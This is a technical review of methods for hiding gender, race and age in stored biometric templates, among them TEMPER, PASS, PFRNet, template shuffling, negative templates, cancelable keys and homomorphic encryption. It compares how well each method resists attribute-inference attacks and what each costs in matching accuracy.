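The classifier needs constant retraining because each change to the transform can move the trait to a different part of the template. In step 2, the transform minimises a sum of two terms:

L = L_identity + λ L_privacy.

The weight λ sets how much matching accuracy the researchers will give up for privacy. The classifier used in training stands in for an unknown attacker, so researchers test the transform by freezing it and training new attack models from scratch.

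### Making the classifier wrong or unsure

The older choice for L_privacy rewards the transform for lowering the probability that the classifier assigns to the true value. Roy and Boddeti showed with a three-category example that this can leave the classifier confident about the wrong values, which also reveals information.

Training the template transform to make the classifier wrong can keep the training from settling. If the classifier learns that high values mean "woman", the transform does best by giving women low values. The classifier then learns the new rule, and the transform switches back. In a toy model where each network had a single weight, Roy and Boddeti found that the two weights could circle the balance point without reaching it. When they instead rewarded the transform for high entropy in the classifier's output, the weights converged. Swapping the groups gains nothing under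 this goal, because a confident wrong answer has the same low entropy as a confident right one.

Maximum-entropy training also needs no attribute labels in step 2, because the entropy of the classifier's output doesn't depend on the true answer. Researchers can therefore train the classifier on a small labelled collection and the transform on a much larger unlabelled one.

The 2019 test on faces tried to hide the direction of the light in photographs of 38 people lit from five directions. A newly trained attacker identified the direction 57% of the time when the template had been trained to maximize a classifier's error, and 40% of the time when it had been trained to maximize the entropy of the classifier's predictions. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. Both versions of the template identified people with 89% accuracy.

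Gender is harder to hide than lighting. The lighting in a photograph is unrelated to who the person is, so a perfect method could remove it without losing identifying information. Roy and Boddeti point out that a method can fully achieve both goals, performing the task and hiding the attribute, only when the task and the attribute are independent. The system that hid lighting also only had to choose among 38 people from its training data, whereas a face matcher has to compare people it wasn't trained on.

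### The same answer for everyone

A classifier that gives everybody the same answer reveals nothing, whatever the answer is. Morales, Fierrez and colleagues (2019), in *SensitiveNets*, used this as the training goal. Their penalty for each template is

Λ = log(1 + |0.9 − P(D)|),

where D is a fixed label, such as "male", and P(D) is the probability that the classifier gives to it. The penalty is 0 if the classifier rates the face as 90% likely to be male, and 0.59 if it rates the face as 10% likely to be male. Training therefore pushes women and men alike towards "male".

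To preserve identity, they used groups of three photographs: an anchor A, another photograph P of the same person, and a photograph N of someone else. The identity term is

L_identity = ‖A − P‖² − ‖A − N‖² + 0.2,

which falls as the stranger's template moves further from the anchor than the same person's does. If the squared distances are 0.5 to P and 0.6 to N, the term is 0.1. They trained on about 100,000 triples in which the stranger was still too close.

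The transform is a stack of layers, trained one after another. After each layer, Morales and colleagues retrained the classifiers on the new templates to find any traces of the attribute that the layer had left. They needed at least three layers. To hide gender and ethnicity together, they alternated between the two, always pushing the classifiers toward predicting "male" and the first of three ethnic groups.

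In their first tests, face matching accuracy on LFW fell only from 98.4% to 95.8%. The accuracy of a new neural network, trained as an attacker on only 9,000 images, fell from 97.7% to 58.8% on gender and from 98.8% to 55.1% on ethnicity, where blind guessing gives 33%. When Öztürk and colleagues rebuilt the method and trained attackers on about 3.1 million images, gender leakage never fell below 92%.

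One possible reason is that the goal is too easy to meet. A transform can shift every template the same distance in the "male" direction, and the classifier will call everyone male. The differences between women and men remain, so a new classifier needs only a different threshold to tell them apart.

### Several classifiers at once

Training against one classifier can also fail because the classifier forgets. Suppose a template holds gender in one direction, A, and the classifier learns to detect it there. The transform then moves gender to another direction, B. As the classifier learns to detect gender in B, it loses its ability to detect it in A, so the transform can move gender back to A.

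Dhar, Gleason and colleagues, in *PASS* (2021), dealt with this by training against several classifiers and retraining only one of them in each round. While one classifier learns to read direction B, another still reads A, so moving gender back no longer helps. Their transform is a single layer that shortens a template from 512 values to 256. For m groups, the penalty from classifier k is

L_k = −(1/m) Σᵢ log oₖ,ᵢ,

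where oₖ,ᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to group i. For two groups, this is 0.69 when the classifier outputs 50% for each, and 1.20 when it outputs 90% and 10%. The transform then minimises

L = L_class + λ maxₖ L_k,

so the penalty always comes from the classifier that is furthest from guessing. L_class keeps identity in the template. It comes from another classifier, which has to name the person in each training photograph, out of 58,020 people in the version that hides gender.

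Dhar and colleagues hid gender better by retraining one classifier at a time than by retraining all of them in every round. Before the transform, a small neural network read gender from the ArcFace templates with 82.1% accuracy. Its accuracy was still 81.8% when they retrained all the classifiers, but fell to 73.7% when they retrained one at a time. The true match rate at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 fell from 95.3% to 94.6%.

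The 82.1% suggests that their attacker was weak, since the best attacker tested by Öztürk and colleagues scored 96.0% at reading gender from other ArcFace templates. Öztürk and colleagues also tested PASS, which reduced leakage to 91.0% at best, and the matcher then rejected 23.5% of genuine pairs.

PASS and related methods also work on templates of other body traits. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (2026) tested them on eye movements, voices and ways of walking. On one set of eye-movement templates, PASS reduced leakage more than the three other methods that work on finished templates. The largest gains were for voices, where one speaker recognition network's gender leakage fell from 86.1% to 52.1% with little effect on matching.

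### Making the groups' statistics equal

Some methods need no classifier during training. They compare statistics of the templates of women and men, and push these statistics together. PFRNet, which Bortolato, Ivanovska and colleagues, in *Learning privacy-enhancing face representations through feature disentanglement* (2020), introduced, does this with an autoencoder that splits each template into two codes. One has 496 values and should hold identity, and the other has 16 and should hold gender. Training combines three penalties:

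- The reconstruction penalty is the distance between the original template and the one that the decoder rebuilds from both codes.
- The matching penalty is the distance between the average identity codes of women and men, plus the same distance for the averages of the squared values.
- The separation penalty falls as the average gender codes of women and men move apart.

The reconstruction penalty preserves identity. The decoder can rebuild the template only if the two codes together hold nearly everything in it, and the gender code is too short to hold much, so the other code must hold most of it. PFRNet therefore needs gender labels but no identity labels.

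| Photo collection | Gender errors, original | Gender errors, PFRNet | Equal error rate, original | Equal error rate, PFRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 1.8% | 43.5% | 5.9% | 8.6% |
| LFW | 4.9% | 41.4% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| Adience | 14.5% | 50.2% | 5.6% | 6.4% |

The attacker in this table is a logistic regression, a linear classifier. The proof behind LEACE shows that linear classifiers fail when the groups have the same average, and the matching penalty is designed to make these averages equal. The test therefore used the kind of attacker PFRNet was best suited to defeat.

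Matching the average squares doesn't close this gap. In the earlier example where only the product of two template values reveals gender, both groups have the same averages and the same average squares, so PFRNet's matching penalty would be 0. Öztürk and colleagues found that PFRNet either left gender leakage at 92% or more, or reduced the true match rate to almost zero.

*ASPECD* (Rot, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) extends PFRNet to attributes with several groups by adding up the matching penalty over every pair of groups. After splitting a template into an identity code and an attribute code, it replaces the attribute code with the average one from the training data, then decodes both codes into a template of the original length. Protected and unprotected templates can therefore share one database, and each user can choose which traits to hide. Any trace of gender left in the identity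 code passes through the decoder, so the protection depends on how well the split worked.

FaRM (2022), which Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi designed for text, also trains without a classifier. It spreads out the representations within each group so that their values vary as independently as possible. On face templates, it was the best of the earlier methods compared with TEMPER at hiding gender almost completely.

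### Limiting the information that a template keeps

The privacy funnel, an idea from 2014, sets the goal in terms of information. If X is the original template, S the sensitive attribute and Z the new template, the transform should maximise

I(X;Z) − α I(S;Z).

Z should keep as much information as possible about the original template and as little as possible about the attribute, and α sets how heavily leaks are penalised. Nobody can compute these amounts of information exactly for templates of hundreds of values, so Razeghi, Rahimi and Marcel (2024), in *Deep Variational Privacy Funnel*, replaced them with estimates that neural networks can optimise.

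For the first quantity, a decoder rebuilds X from Z, and a better reconstruction means that Z has kept more. For the second, they derived two options. One uses an attribute classifier on Z. The other starts from

I(S;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S),

which takes all the information that Z keeps about the template and subtracts the part that remains useful to someone who already knows the attribute. A second decoder, which receives Z together with the true gender, estimates that part. Training then rewards a short summary that is enough to rebuild the face once the gender is known, so Z has no need to contain gender itself.

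They reported results only for the version with a classifier. As printed in the paper, one training step adjusts the transform, the decoder and the attribute classifier together, and rewards all three when the classifier does badly. This is a weakness, since a transform can then score well because the classifier is poor, even if gender is still easy to detect.

Their estimates for unprotected templates also look doubtful. On FairFace, a racially diverse face dataset, race had an entropy of about 2.5 bits, and they estimated that only 0.10 to 0.17 bits of uncertainty remained once the template was known. If that were right, the best possible classifier would be wrong on at most about 8% of faces, but theirs was wrong on 23% to 25%.

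The method preserves identity only through reconstruction, as PFRNet does. The original tests measured matching at a false match rate of 1 in 10, which is far too loose for any operator. An extended paper, *Deep Privacy Funnel Model* (Razeghi, Rahimi and Marcel, 2024), reported a controllable trade-off and substantially less leakage. Öztürk and colleagues found that a version based on the public code had a true match rate of 8.2% at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 when gender leakage was close to chance.

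### How TEMPER works

TEMPER, short for template entropy regularisation, combines maximum-entropy training with truncation. The transform multiplies the original template x by a matrix W, adds a constant b and scales the result to length 1:

r(x) = (Wx + b) / ‖Wx + b‖.

If W has 42 rows, the new template has 42 numbers. The operator keeps only W and b after training, and everything else described below is used to find good values for them.

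Training begins with the W and b that compute the leading principal components, so the transform is initially PCA truncation. Its output can already be used to tell people apart before any training on gender. Öztürk and colleagues computed these components from 500,000 training images, after rescaling each template value to the same spread.

The attribute classifier used in training has two heads, one a neural network with three hidden layers and the other linear. Both receive the new templates after each value has been rescaled to the same average and spread. Without this rescaling, the transform could confuse the classifier by squeezing all the templates close together, but anyone who stretched them out again could still find the trait.

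The classifier trains on the current batch and on one of the 256 most recent batches, which the software keeps in memory. The older batches serve the same purpose as the several classifiers in PASS, because they keep the classifier training on places where the transform previously encoded gender. The classifier takes three training steps for each step of the transform.

**Entropy term.** With the classifier fixed, the transform minimises

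L_ent = −average of ½[H(q₁) + H(q₂)],

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the two heads give for a template, and H is their entropy. The term is lowest when both heads output equal probabilities for every group.

**Similarity term.** For every pair of photographs of the same person in a batch, the software compares the similarity of the new templates with that of the original ones:

L_rel = average of (r·r′ − x·x′)².

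If two photographs of Anna had a similarity of 0.70 before the transform and have 0.80 after it, the penalty is 0.01.

During training, the transform is part of a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to its codes and penalises codes that stray from a standard distribution. This limits how much information the codes can hold. Like PFRNet, the autoencoder has two codes, the new template before scaling and an attribute code of 32 values. A decoder rebuilds the original template from noisy versions of both. The reconstruction penalty L_rec is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt templates.

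For the template code, the penalty for straying is

L_KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1),

where μⱼ is the value of number j and σⱼ the amount of noise on it. It is 0 when every μⱼ is 0 and every σⱼ is 1, in which case the code says nothing about the face. The attribute code has a similar penalty, L′_KL, but its standard distribution has a different centre for each group. This gives the decoder another place to find gender, so that the template doesn't have to supply it.

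The total penalty for a template of k numbers is

L = L_rec + 100 L_rel + (0.1/k) L_KL + (1/32) L′_KL + λ L_ent.

An operator chooses only k and λ. The other weights were the same in all the main experiments.

### Why maximum entropy is not enough by itself

Maximising entropy removes the trait only if the classifier is the best possible one. Such a classifier outputs the true probability of each group given the template. The average entropy of its outputs is then exactly H(C|R), the uncertainty that remains about the trait C after seeing the template R. Öztürk and colleagues fill each training batch with equal numbers of people from all m groups, so H(C) is log₂ m bits, and

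average entropy = log₂ m − I(C;R).

Raising the entropy by 0.1 bits therefore removes 0.1 bits of information about the trait. The balanced batches matter because if nine in ten people in a batch were men, the best classifier would give every face a 90% probability of being male even when the template hid gender perfectly, and the entropy term would keep pushing that probability towards 50%.

The equation does not hold for any other classifier. In the same two-value example, a linear classifier can do no better than output 50% for everyone, so its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum, even though the template reveals the full bit of gender. In practice, the training classifier always lags somewhat, because it has only three steps to adjust to each change. One variant of TEMPER kept the training classifier at 51.8% or less, while a newly trained attacker reached at least 62.2%.

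Even a perfect classifier would leave another problem. A transform that gave everyone the same template would fully satisfy the entropy term, because every classifier would have to guess, but nobody could use the template to recognise faces. This happened with the privacy funnel's public code at its strongest privacy setting, where the average similarity was 0.995 both for two photographs of one person and for photographs of strangers.

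TEMPER's similarity term discourages making all templates the same. If they were, every similarity would be 1, and a pair of Anna's photographs that used to score 0.70 would add (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09 to the loss. The term covers only pairs from the same person, so it doesn't directly keep strangers apart. Even so, with templates of 22 numbers and gender leakage near chance, same-person pairs scored on average 0.743 higher than pairs of strangers, compared with 0.741 for the original templates. However, strangers' scores varied more, as they do with any short template, and the unusually high ones cause false matches.

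### What each part of TEMPER contributes

Öztürk and colleagues removed parts of TEMPER one by one to see which mattered. The table shows the results for gender with 42 numbers and λ = 30. The true match rates are at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Version | Gender leakage | True match rate |
|---|---|---|
| PCA truncation only | 70.7% | 92.0% |
| Complete TEMPER | 51.7% | 81.0% |
| No autoencoder | 52.6% | 81.1% |
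| No autoencoder or memory | 52.4% | 84.0% |
| No autoencoder, memory or similarity term | 53.6% | 70.9% |
| No memory or similarity term (base model) | 51.2% | 77.4% |
| Base model, random start | 71.8% | 1.7% |
| Complete TEMPER, random start | 65.8% | 81.9% |

The model's initial weights matter most. When the base model started with random weights instead of the principal components, its true match rate fell from 77.4% to 1.7%, and gender became easier to predict. The complete version kept its matching accuracy when it started with random weights, but it leaked much more attribute information.

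The similarity term is the most useful of the added parts. Adding it without the autoencoder or the memory raised the true match rate from 70.9% to 84.0% and slightly lowered leakage. For race, with λ = 3, it raised the true match rate from 41.0% to 83.9%.

The autoencoder and the memory add little, since removing both improved face matching and raised leakage by only 0.7 percentage points. The autoencoder did make the result more reliable. Across three training runs with different random seeds, gender leakage was near chance in all three with the autoencoder but in only one without it. When the similarity term and the autoencoder were both missing, adding the memory cut the true match rate from 70.9% to 49.6%.

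A more complex transform performed worse. When Öztürk and colleagues replaced the matrix in the base model with a neural network that output 480 numbers, the true match rate was 0.4% and gender leakage was 64.3%. The template was also much longer, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the network from that of length.

With templates of 42 numbers, raising the privacy weight λ from 3 to 100 lowered leakage only from 54.5% to 52.0%, while the true match rate fell from 92.1% to 70.8%. The lower weight is the better choice for most uses, since it lost no matching accuracy compared with truncation and removed most of the leakage that truncation had left. The same happened with a larger face recognition network, where leakage at this length was 53.7% for TEMPER and 65.6% for truncation.

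Much of the protection still comes from shortening the template. With the template cut to 22 numbers, truncation alone lowered gender leakage from 96.0% to 58.4%, and TEMPER with λ = 3 lowered it to 52.2%. Truncation accounted for 37.6 points of the 43.8-point drop, or 86%. At 42 numbers, its share was 61%.

Training against a classifier can't make up for a long template. With 128 numbers, leakage was 72.0% at a weight of λ = 3 and still 58.0% at λ = 300. With 256 numbers, it was at least 95.5% at every weight, almost the same as with no protection. The training classifier probably misses some of the weak clues in a long template.

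### Hiding several attributes together

Each TEMPER model removes one attribute, and Öztürk and colleagues leave removing several at once to future work. A version trained to hide gender probably leaves race about as readable as truncation does. When templates are truncated to 42 numbers, a classifier identifies race with 48.5% accuracy across four groups. Storing two templates for each person, one without gender and one without race, would not help, because a thief could read race from the first and gender from the second.

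Several of the older methods handle more than one attribute. SensitiveNets alternates between them during training. MultiPASS, an extension of PASS, has a separate set of classifiers for each attribute and adds up their penalties:

L = L_class + λₐ Lₐ + λ_b L_b.

Dhar and colleagues used MultiPASS to hide gender and skin tone together. Their attacker's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 68.4% on gender and from 87.2% to 79.2% on skin tone, which was divided into three groups. The true match rate at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 fell from 95.3% to 93.4%. Surprisingly, MultiPASS hid gender better than the version of PASS that targeted gender alone. The two versions were trained on different photo collections, so the gain may come from the data.

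ASPECD hides attributes one after another, with a separate module for each. Rot and colleagues found that the first module hides its attribute best. On ArcFace templates, hiding ethnicity first and then gender raised the share of genuine pairs the matcher rejected from 6.9% to 14.3%, at a false match rate of 1%. In the opposite order, the matcher rejected about half of genuine pairs. But with ethnicity first, the area under the curve for predicting gender fell only from 0.991 to 0.936, so gender remained easy to predict.

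All three methods treat each attribute separately, so they can miss a leak that appears only when attributes are combined. Suppose a template reveals only whether someone is in a group of Asian women and African men or a group of Asian men and African women. If all four kinds of people are equally common, a gender classifier and a race classifier are both right half the time. But an attacker who learns the person's race from another source, such as a surname, can work out their gender. A training classifier for the combined groups would detect this leak, but it would need enough examples of every combination, which is difficult with many groups.

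The other approach is to retrain the face recognition network itself. DebFace (Gong, Liu and Jain, 2020) does this for age, gender and race together. In the comparison by Dhar and colleagues, its true match rate was 89.5% at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, compared with 95.0% for MultiPASS and 97.4% for unprotected ArcFace. Part of the gap may come from weaker starting networks, because training a top face recognition network from scratch is difficult and expensive.

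Face-CPFNet, which Chen, Yao and colleagues published in 2025, is the most recent method of this kind. It separates a face's identity from its soft biometrics and aims to protect privacy at two levels. Öztürk and colleagues left it and DebFace out of their comparison because neither works on templates that an operator has already stored.

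## Can the attributes be hidden without being removed?

The attributes can be hidden as long as the attacker lacks something that the matcher needs. These methods keep the identifying information in the template but shuffle, replace, transform or encrypt it so that an ordinary attribute classifier fails. If anyone with a copy of the software can compare two protected templates, an attacker can usually recover gender from the comparisons. Requiring a secret key prevents this. Encryption hides gender, race and age at once and barely reduces matching accuracy, but it makes each comparison very slow, and whoever holds the key can still read all three attributes.

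### Shuffling the template

Attribute classifiers depend on each value keeping the same position in the template. A logistic regression that gives value 17 a large weight will fail if value 17 comes from a different part of each person's template. *PE-MIU* (Terhörst, Riehl and colleagues, 2020) therefore cuts a template into small blocks, called minimum information units, and stores them in random order. To compare two templates, it looks for the pairing of blocks with the best total match. The method needs no training or attribute labels, and it does not target any particular trait.

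Suppose a template has six values, split into blocks of two. Anna's template is (0.6, 0.2; −0.3, 0.5; 0.1, −0.5), and the software shuffles the blocks and stores it as (0.1, −0.5; 0.6, 0.2; −0.3, 0.5). A new photograph of Anna gives (0.5, 0.3; −0.4, 0.5; 0, −0.5). Its similarity to the stored template is −0.49 when the two are compared position by position. If the software instead compares every new block with every stored one, the best pairing gives 0.36 + 0.37 + 0.25 = 0.98, the same as without shuffling.

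The free choice of pairing also helps strangers. If Beth's template is (−0.3, 0.5; 0.5, 0.3; 0.4, −0.4), its similarity to Anna's is 0.16 in the original order but 0.94 with the best pairing. This is a deliberately unlucky case, and the measured losses were much smaller. Osorio-Roig and colleagues list the first results for gender, the only attribute in their overview of the method:

| Photo collection | Gender accuracy, original | Gender accuracy, shuffled | Equal error rate, original | Equal error rate, shuffled |
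|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 89.5% | 50.2% | 0.49% | 0.56% |
| Adience | 89.8% | 44.7% | 3.27% | 3.63% |
| ColorFeret | 97.6% | 51.9% | 2.15% | 3.11% |

They then ran the software themselves, training four types of classifier on shuffled templates from one collection and testing them on another. Gender accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 70.9%. Matching held up well even at a strict threshold: at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the share of genuine pairs that the matcher rejected rose from 2.1% to 2.2% on LFW and stayed at 16.7% on ColorFeret. (The paper labels this false match rate as a hundred times lower, which its own equal error rates rule out.)

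The protection looks weaker on newer templates. In *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks*, Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025) predicted gender from shuffled ArcFace and AdaFace templates with 72% to 88% accuracy. The higher figures come from CelebSet, which shows only 80 people, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognize those people rather than their gender.

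A template of 128 values in blocks of four would have 32 blocks and about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, but an attacker doesn't need to know the order to compare templates. The matcher finds a good pairing without it, and anyone can run the public software. Lookalikes therefore still get high scores, which Osorio-Roig and colleagues used in a matching attack to recover gender with about 88% accuracy.

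### Storing what a face is not

Terhörst, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Enhancement of Soft-biometric Privacy with Negative Face Recognition*, store only false statements about a face. Their software works in three steps:

1. A neural network enlarges the 128-value FaceNet template to 4,096 values.
2. The software sorts each value into one of k bins, where k is 3 or 4. It sets the borders so that each bin holds about the same number of training faces. The resulting list of bin numbers is the positive template.
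3. At each position, the software replaces the bin number with one of the other numbers, chosen at random. It stores only this negative template.

Take six positions and three bins. Anna's positive template is (1, 3, 2, 2, 1, 3), and the software might store (2, 1, 3, 1, 3, 2), which is wrong everywhere. When someone asks to be recognised, the software computes the positive template of the new photograph and calculates

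score = 1 − (positions where the two templates agree) / (all positions).

A new photograph of Anna gives (1, 3, 2, 2, 1, 2), which agrees with the stored template only at the last position. The score is the fraction of positions that disagree, so hers is 0.83. Beth's photograph gives (2, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1), which agrees at three positions and scores 0.5. A high score means the same person, because the template stores values that do not describe Anna, and a new photograph of her should rarely agree with them.

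If two positive templates differ at D of L positions, each of those positions has a 1/(k − 1) chance of agreeing with the negative template, so the expected score is 1 − D/(L(k − 1)). The enlargement reduces the effect of the random replacement on the score. For two strangers whose bins match only by chance, the replacement gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.17 with six positions, but only 0.006 with 4,096.

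The training needs identity labels but no attribute labels, and the method covers all traits together. Terhörst and colleagues tested it with classifiers they trained on negative templates, and reported how far each classifier's accuracy fell. The table shows the best classifier's resulting accuracy on ColorFeret with three bins, assuming the reported reductions are relative to the original accuracy.

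| Trait | Best attacker, original | Reduction, random forest | Reduction, support vector machine | Best attacker, negative templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.3% | 22.2% | 4.5% | 92.3% |
| Age group | 57.4% | 30.2% | 11.1% | 51.0% |
| Race | 88.7% | 14.6% | 4.1% | 85.1% |

The random forest, a set of decision trees, had the large drops in accuracy when predicting the attributes. The support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between groups, lost little accuracy, so an attacker would choose it. The equal error rate for matching rose from 2.0% to 3.2%.

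Each stored value rules out one of three bins, which reveals log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 bits about that position. The 4,096 positions together reveal up to 2,400 bits, though many are redundant, and gender is a single bit. This may be why so much attribute information remains. With four bins, each stored value reveals less (0.42 bits), but the support vector machine's gender accuracy still fell by only 7.4%, and the equal error rate reached 4.2%.

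Terhörst and colleagues also warn about an attacker who has several negative templates made from the same positive one. With three bins, two different wrong values at a position reveal the right one. On average, two negative templates reveal the right value at half of the positions, and five reveal it at 94%. The researchers recommend training a different enlargement network for each database, so that a thief cannot combine templates stolen from two operators. Anyone with one operator's software could still compare labelled faces with the stored templates.

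### Adding noise

Enough random noise hides traits, but it harms matching first. An earlier method from Terhörst's group added noise to templates and seemed to reduce gender accuracy on ColorFeret from about 90% to 65%. It also gave each template a random length between 1 and 100, which confuses classifiers such as logistic regression. When Terhörst and colleagues rescaled the noisy templates to length 1, as any attacker could, most of this protection disappeared. They chose a noise level that gave about the same equal error rate as negative face recognition with three bins. At that level, the support vector machine's gender accuracy fell by 3.6%, while the matcher rejected 23.5% of genuine pairs, up from 14.2%, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

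Differential privacy quantifies how much noise is enough. A method is ε-differentially private if swapping one input for any other changes the probability of each possible output by a factor of at most e^ε, so a small ε means the output reveals little about the input. The usual method adds a random number to every value, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a bell shape with a sharp peak. The distribution's scale is the largest possible difference between two inputs divided by ε.

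Kaushik and colleagues set this difference to 2, the greatest distance between two templates of length 1, and found that ε had to be 0.1 or less for full protection. The scale is then at least 20, and the noise on each value has a standard deviation of about 28. A typical value in a 512-number template of length 1 is about 0.04. (The recipe actually calls for the sum of the absolute differences, which can reach about 45, so a scale of 20 guarantees an ε of about 2.3.)

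Adding noise to AdaFace templates from CelebSet cut gender accuracy from 96.9% to 48.1% and identification accuracy from 99.4% to 1.3%. Random guessing among the 80 people would be right 1.25% of the time, so the noise had removed the identity information as well.

Milder noise works poorly because it obscures the small differences that separate similar faces, yet a classifier can still detect gender by combining weak traces from hundreds of values.

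### A small network for each person

The lookalike problem might go away if a thief can't compare stored records with each other. Groß, Heindorf and Terhörst (2025) therefore store a small neural network for each person, called a model-template or MOTE, in *A Responsible Face Recognition Approach for Small and Mid-Scale Systems*. The network takes the ordinary 512-number template of a new photograph and outputs the probability that the photograph shows that person.

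A network needs many examples, but the operator may have only one photograph of Anna, so the software generates the rest. For other people with several photographs each, it subtracts each person's average template from their individual templates and models the distribution of the differences, separately for men and women. It then adds random draws from these distributions to Anna's template to produce synthetic templates of her under other conditions. The network learns to accept these and reject other people's templates.

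Groß and colleagues ran the matching attack on the result. It guessed gender with 50.0% to 50.3% balanced accuracy, compared with 89% to 93% for shuffled templates. They explain that the networks are not calibrated to one another, so a score of 0.3 from Anna's network does not mean the same thing as 0.3 from Beth's. The attack predicted the same gender for everybody.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack that gives everyone the same answer scores 50% no matter how much information remains. The published test doesn't cover an attacker who rescales each network's scores before comparing them, finds the template that scores highest on Anna's network and reads gender from it, or trains a classifier on the networks' weights.

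The loss of accuracy depends on the face recognition network. For ArcFace, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the share of genuine pairs that the matcher rejected rose from 3.9% to 5.6% on Adience and stayed near 2.6% on LFW. For MagFace, it rose from 3.6% to 9.9% on Adience and from 2.9% to 7.9% on ColorFeret.

Groß and colleagues recommend the method only for small and medium-sized systems. Enrolling a person took about 4 to 7 seconds instead of 0.1 to 0.2. Each network takes up 297 KB, 7.6 times the 39.2 KB they give for an ordinary template. But a template of 512 numbers at the usual four bytes each needs only about 2 KB, so the network could be closer to 145 times as large. Storing networks for a million people would take about 300 GB, and searching them one after another would take about five minutes at 0.31 milliseconds per decision.

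### Templates that change with a key

A cancelable-template system gives each person a secret key and uses it to distort their template in the same way for every new photograph. If a thief steals the database, the operator issues new keys and makes new templates.

BioHashing, a common version, uses the key to generate a random matrix, multiplies the template by it and reduces each resulting number to a 0 or 1. The system compares two of these binary templates by counting the positions where they differ. Index-of-Maximum hashing makes a series of random projections and records only which entry was largest in each.

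Melzi, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2025), in *Cancelable Face Biometrics With Soft-Biometric Privacy Enhancement*, tested what these templates reveal with and without the key. As long as the keys were secret and different for each person, a neural network did no better than guessing, with about 50% for sex and 33% for ethnicity in three groups. To simulate stolen keys, they gave everyone the same key and trained the network on the result:

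| Method | Sex, keys stolen | Ethnicity, keys stolen |
|---|---|---|
| BioHashing | 87% | 79% |
| Hashing with a random neural network | 76% | 66% |
| Index-of-Maximum hashing | 70% | 54% |

As in the tests of Multi-IVE, the attacker trained on only about 4,200 faces, so these figures are probably too low.

Matching was also more accurate with secret keys than without them. This gain is partly an artefact, because two strangers with different keys get very different templates even if their faces are alike. The system is then checking the key as well as the face, so this part of the gain disappears when an impostor has stolen Anna's key.

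To limit the damage from stolen keys, Melzi and colleagues first ran Multi-IVE, which removes the components that best predict sex, age and ethnicity, and then applied the keyed distortion. An attacker with the stolen keys did worse against this combination than against either method alone, most clearly when up to about 350 components were removed. The equal error rate was no higher than with Multi-IVE alone, but Multi-IVE itself increases matching errors, which grow quickly at around 350 removed components.

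### Comparing encrypted templates

Ordinary encryption protects a template in storage, but the server has to decrypt it before each comparison. Homomorphic encryption lets the server calculate with the encrypted numbers. For example, a toy version of the RSA cipher encrypts a number by raising it to the third power and keeping the remainder after division by 33, so 3 becomes 27 and 2 becomes 8. The server multiplies 27 by 8 without learning the original numbers, and again keeps the remainder, which is 18. Whoever knows the private key, 7, raises 18 to the seventh power and takes the remainder to get 6, which is 3 × 2.

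This toy cipher can only multiply, and anyone could break it by trying all 33 values. Fully homomorphic encryption uses much larger numbers, adds randomness, and allows both additions and multiplications, which is all that a similarity score needs. In the system of Yalavarthi, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Privacy in Face Analytics Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, a comparison runs as follows:

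1. The user's device computes the template and encrypts it.
2. The server multiplies the encrypted template by an encrypted stored one, value by value.
3. The server adds up the products. It can't pick single values out of an encrypted list, so it shifts the list by half its length, adds it to itself, then shifts by a quarter, and so on. A list of 512 values takes nine rounds.
4. The server returns the encrypted score, which only the holder of the private key can read.

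Encryption itself barely reduces accuracy. Kaushik and colleagues tested AdaFace templates on CelebSet, where identification was correct 99.4% of the time without protection, 97.95% after the templates were compressed to 64 numbers to save time, and 97.91% after they were also encrypted. To test for leaks, they trained a classifier on the encrypted data and report an area under the curve of at most 0.52 for gender, age and ethnicity, where 0.5 is chance. Running a classifier on raw encrypted text is a weak attack, however, so the assurance comes mainly from the mathematics of the cipher.

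Some of the published figures must be mislabelled. The 2025 results for ArcFace on the Chicago Face Database match, to two decimal places, the 2024 results for FaceNet on a different collection, Balanced Faces in the Wild. Both papers label the AdaFace results on CelebSet the same way.

Comparing encrypted templates is slow. Kaushik and colleagues measured 9.5 seconds for computing an encrypted similarity between templates of 512 numbers, and 1.1 seconds when the templates were compressed to 64 numbers. They call these identification times but don't give the number of stored faces. If each time covers one comparison, searching 10,000 faces would take about 26 hours with the full templates and three hours with the compressed ones. Designs that process many stored templates in one operation would be faster.

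### Who holds the key

In the 2024 system the user holds the key, and in the 2025 threat model the server never has it. This suits a phone or an online account better than a door, which would have to rely on a score decrypted by the visitor's own device. People on a police watchlist will not help with decryption, so the police or someone acting for them must hold the key. Encryption then protects against thieves and contractors but not against function creep, because the operator can decrypt the templates whenever it likes.

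A server can classify gender, age and ethnicity without decrypting the templates. Yalavarthi and colleagues ran classifiers for these traits on encrypted templates and got the same accuracy as on unprotected ones. The results are also encrypted, so the server learns nothing, but the key holder can read them. The paper presents this as a useful feature, which it is when the user holds the key.

A stolen key undoes the protection. Both papers therefore add a second layer, PolyProtect, which turns each run of five template values into one number using coefficients and exponents specific to the person:

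p = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + … + c₅v₅^e₅.

PolyProtect makes it harder to rebuild the face, but it hardly hides traits. With PolyProtect alone, gender prediction from AdaFace templates was 95.8% accurate, compared with 96.9% without protection. Yalavarthi and colleagues also cite attacks on the type of encryption they use, which works with approximate numbers. These attacks apply when a system computes statistics such as averages and variances.

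All of this supports the objection that attackers can recover the hidden information once they have what the matcher has. For shuffled blocks and negative templates, they need only the comparison software, which has to be assumed public. For cancelable templates and encryption, they need a key, which an operator can guard, replace or leave with someone else.

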